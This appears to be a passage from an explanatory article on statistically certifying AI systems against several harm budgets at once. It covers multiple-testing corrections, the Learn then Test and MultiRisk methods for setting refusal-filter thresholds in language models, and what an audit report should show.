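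The 40 per cent figure applies when the auditor makes claims about individual harms, such as "the robot meets its noise limit". It does not apply when the auditor certifies the robot only if it passes all ten tests. A robot just over all ten limits would then have to pass every test by chance, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion. The robot most likely to be wrongly certified is just over one limit and far below the other nine, and even that robot has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) cites Berger (1982) for the general result that tests which must all succeed need no correction.

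The table shows how strict each test must be to keep the overall chance of a wrong claim at or below 5 per cent. It uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of opportunities for a wrong claim.

| Claim | Error allowed in each test |
|---|---|
| This system meets all ten budgets | 5% |
| This system meets the six budgets listed here | 0.5% |
| Of 20 systems tested, this one meets all ten budgets | 0.25% |
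| Each of the 20 systems meets the budgets listed beside it | 0.025% |

Requiring a pass on every test creates a different problem, because good systems often fail. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rules for releasing product changes. Under these rules, measures that must not get worse need no correction for wrong passes, but Spotify has to plan larger experiments to avoid wrong failures. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the example of two independent tests, each of which an effective drug has an 80 per cent chance of passing. The drug passes both only 64 per cent of the time, and would pass all of ten such tests only 11 per cent of the time.

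Suppose a system causes each of ten harms independently in 1 per cent of episodes, and the limit for each harm is 5 per cent. In an audit of 59 episodes that allows no failures, the system passes all ten tests 0.3 per cent of the time. With 300 episodes, the auditor can allow up to 8 failures for each harm, and the system passes all ten tests about 96 per cent of the time.

*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* mentions a proposal to offset such losses by relaxing each test. The FDA does not accept this, because it weakens the evidence on every endpoint. For the robot, relaxing each test from 5 to 10 per cent would double the chance of certifying one that exceeds a single budget.

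### Choosing among many candidates

Designers often test many versions of a system and submit the best. If 20 versions are all just over one budget and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for checking a trained system against several budgets. Designers test each candidate setting, such as a threshold for a filter, against each budget. Each test produces a p-value, which is small when the results would be unlikely from a system over its limit. The designers keep the largest p-value for each setting, so a setting qualifies only if the evidence is strong for every harm. They then correct for the number of settings tested. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted error, every setting that qualifies meets every budget. The designers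 can then use the same data to choose the qualifying setting with the most reward.

The Bonferroni correction becomes severe when there are many settings. Three thresholds with ten values each form 1,000 combinations, so a δ of 10 per cent leaves 0.01 per cent for each. To avoid dividing δ, designers can test the settings in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the most promising and stopping at the first failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that settings passed much more readily this way. In one experiment, they set two limits for an image classifier and searched about a million pairs of thresholds. A related method, which passes the error allowance from each approved setting to its neighbours, broke a limit in 10 per cent of trials, the rate they had permitted.

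*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) shows what can happen without a correction in a system that suppresses intensive care alarms. The researchers set a 5 per cent limit on the risk that a suppressed alarm was genuine. When they chose the highest threshold that appeared to meet this limit, the system exceeded it on new data in two thirds of runs. When they used a confidence bound but did not correct for the number of thresholds, the system exceeded the limit in 3 of 14 runs. With Learn then Test, it stayed within the limit in every run where the method approved a threshold.

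Corrections can also be stricter than necessary. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) simulated 100 candidate policies with a true harm rate of 1.1 per cent, just over the limit of 1 per cent. With a correction for five tests per policy, at most 0.25 per cent of simulations wrongly certified any policy, although the method allowed up to 5 per cent.

### Meeting budgets on average and meeting them together

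A system can meet every budget and still cause at least one kind of harm in many more episodes than any single budget allows. If each of three harms occurs in 50 of 1,000 episodes, exactly its limit of 5 per cent, and no episode contains more than one of them, then 150 episodes, or 15 per cent, contain a harm.

| How the harms coincide | Episodes with at least one harm |
|---|---|
| Always in the same episodes | 5% |
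| Independently | 14.3% |
| Never in the same episode | 15% |

The three separate rates are identical in every row. If a regulator wants at most 5 per cent of episodes to involve at least one harm, the designers need a joint limit. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains that separate limits guarantee a joint limit if their sum does not exceed it, so three limits of about 1.67 per cent would be enough here. These limits may be too strict, because if the harms always occurred in the same episodes, each could have a rate of 5 per cent and the system would still meet the joint limit.

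Wachi and colleagues report that most training methods replace joint limits with approximations, because solving the exact problem is hard. Testing a joint limit is much easier. The auditor marks an episode as failed if any of the harms occurs, then runs one test on the share of failed episodes. Researchers do the same in drug trials when they count patients who have a heart attack or stroke or die. The FDA warns that a combined measure can improve while the most serious outcome in it becomes more common, so the auditor should still report each harm separately.

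Averages can also hide how often a system exceeds its budgets. Suppose the robot follows its best mixture for budgets of 4 and 4 but keeps to one route for a whole day at a time. It exceeds the near-miss budget on the quarter of days when it takes Fast and the blocked-minute budget on the quarter when it takes Slow, so it exceeds one of the budgets on half of all days. Even if a rota changes the route from parcel to parcel, the counts still vary by chance. If near misses occur independently at an average of 4 per 100 deliveries, about 37 per cent of batches of 100 have 5 or more.

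### MultiRisk

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets three budgets for a trained language model, whereas LARA had one. The system gives each answer three scores and returns it only if every score is within its threshold. Otherwise it refuses to answer. The first two scores come from Llama Guard 3, a model that detects unsafe text. One is the average probability that the answer involves violent crime, indiscriminate weapons or self-harm, and the other covers non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score is perplexity, a measure of uncertainty that is high when the language model gave its own words a low probability.

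The budgets limit the unhelpfulness of refusals, which the researchers measured by having another model rate how unhelpful each refusal was. They do not directly limit harmful answers. Each refusal counts against the first filter the answer fails. A tighter budget therefore allows fewer refusals and lets through more answers with high harm scores.

This structure lets designers set the thresholds one after another. Suppose every refusal counts as 1, the budgets are 10, 5 and 5 per cent, and the designers calibrate on 500 sample prompts. They lower the first threshold until it catches 50 answers. They then lower the second until it catches 25 of the remaining 450, and the third until it catches another 25. The system returns the other 400 answers.

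This simple version, MultiRisk-Base, does not guarantee that the budgets will hold for new prompts. The full version adds an imaginary prompt with the highest possible cost before it calculates each average, so in this example it would catch 49, 24 and 24 answers. If refusals differ in cost, it also allows for errors in the earlier thresholds when setting the later ones.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the full version keeps the expected cost for a new prompt within every budget if three conditions hold. First, the new prompt must come from the same mix as the calibration prompts, which may fail if users learn to evade the filters. Second, the costs must have known bounds. The researchers estimated these from the calibration data, so the guarantee is only approximate in their experiment. Third, the highest thresholds must meet every budget. Very high thresholds refuse nothing, so these budgets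 can always be met together, unlike the robot's budgets of 2.5 and 2.5.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the thresholds chosen from a particular set may still let the system exceed a budget. Learn then Test limits the probability of this.

### Results and the choice of baseline

The researchers calibrated on 500 prompts, tested on another 500, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They raised one budget at a time from 10 to 50 per cent of the highest refusal cost and kept the other two at 10 per cent. Both versions of MultiRisk kept the three costs close to their targets. Their objective, the total unhelpfulness of the answers returned, was also lower than that of three versions of Learn then Test.

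This comparison probably understates how well Learn then Test can do. Joshi and colleagues used it with the Bonferroni correction rather than the ordered tests that Angelopoulos and colleagues had found more effective. They also tightened its budgets to make its guarantee comparable to one on the average loss, assuming the highest possible loss whenever the guarantee failed. With a δ of 5 per cent, this reduces a budget of 10 per cent of the highest loss to about 5.3 per cent. Learn then Test is also more general, because it can limit the harmful answers that get through the filters, a case MultiRisk's proof does not cover.

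A second experiment with invented costs shows when the full version of MultiRisk matters. It used only 20 calibration points, and the second cost was 90 in 1 per cent of cases and at most 1 in the rest. The table gives average costs over 5,000 calibration sets.

| Method | First cost (budget 0.23) | Second cost (budget 0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRisk | 0.085 | 0 |
| MultiRisk-Base | 0.243 | 0.665 |

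About 82 per cent of sets of 20 calibration points contain no case with a loss of 90, so MultiRisk-Base usually set its second threshold from data with no such case. The full version met the budget by switching the second filter off. It would need at least 391 calibration points to use that filter, because with fewer points the imaginary case alone exceeds the budget.

### Tighter limits and the order of the filters

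In the language-model task, tightening a refusal budget raises the objective. The objective measures the unhelpfulness of answers but leaves out refusals, so it can rise simply because the system answers more prompts, even if the system becomes more helpful overall. Suppose each answer has an unhelpfulness of 4 and each refusal 6. If the system refuses 30 per cent of prompts, the objective is 2.8 and refusals add 1.8, for a total of 4.6. If it refuses 10 per cent, the objective rises to 3.6 but the total falls to 4.2. To find out whether tighter limits make the system less helpful overall, designers have to add the unhelpfulness of refusals to the objective.

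The order of the filters matters because each refusal uses only one budget. Suppose a system produces 100 answers, with a budget of 10 refusals for violence and 5 for privacy, and the same 5 answers rank highest on both scores. If the violence filter runs first, it refuses the 10 most violent answers, including those 5. The privacy filter then refuses 5 more, so the system refuses the 10 most violent answers and the 10 worst for privacy. If the privacy filter runs first, it refuses the 5 shared answers, and the violence filter refuses the 10 most violent of the rest. The system then refuses the 15 most violent answers but only the 5 worst for privacy. Both orders produce 15 refusals.

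Joshi and colleagues treat the order of the filters as reflecting the provider's priorities, and they use one order in their language-model experiment. Adding a filter at the end leaves the earlier thresholds unchanged, while adding one at the start can change all of them.

### What a report should show

A regulator or client needs five facts about each harm: how the auditor measured it, its budget, the measured rate, the uncertainty and whether the budget binds. Suppose the town sets budgets of 4 near misses and 7 blocked minutes, and the designers train for 3.4 near misses to leave a margin. A report on 10,000 test deliveries might contain this table:

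| Measure, per 100 deliveries | Budget | Measured rate | Upper bound | Does the budget bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches within half a metre of a person | 4 | 3.43 | 3.81 | Yes, one more would add 0.5 to the reward |
| Minutes blocking the pavement | 7 | 6.58 | 6.70 | No |

Each upper bound has 97.5 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence. For small samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction, which is almost the same as Bonferroni: with ten harms, Šidák requires 99.49 per cent confidence for each bound and Bonferroni requires 99.5. The calculation for near misses assumes that they are independent. If most happen on market days, the auditor should compare whole days instead of single deliveries, which will usually give a higher bound. *New Report*, an announcement from the US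 standards institute NIST, warns that common ways of reporting AI benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

The report should also give the share of days on which the robot exceeded either budget, and describe any harms that nobody had listed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to search for new types of failure, assuming that reviewers notice any type that appears at least ten times. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, there is a 95 per cent chance of finding a particular type if it occurs in about 0.16 per cent of them. For the same chance of finding all of up to 100 types, each has to occur in about 0.24 per cent.

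The last column of the table helps the town decide which limit to reconsider. For the near-miss budget, the column should refer to the stricter limit used in training, since that limit reduces the reward. If the auditor tested more deliveries, the designers could train closer to 4 and still expect to pass, so part of the lost reward comes from the size of the test.
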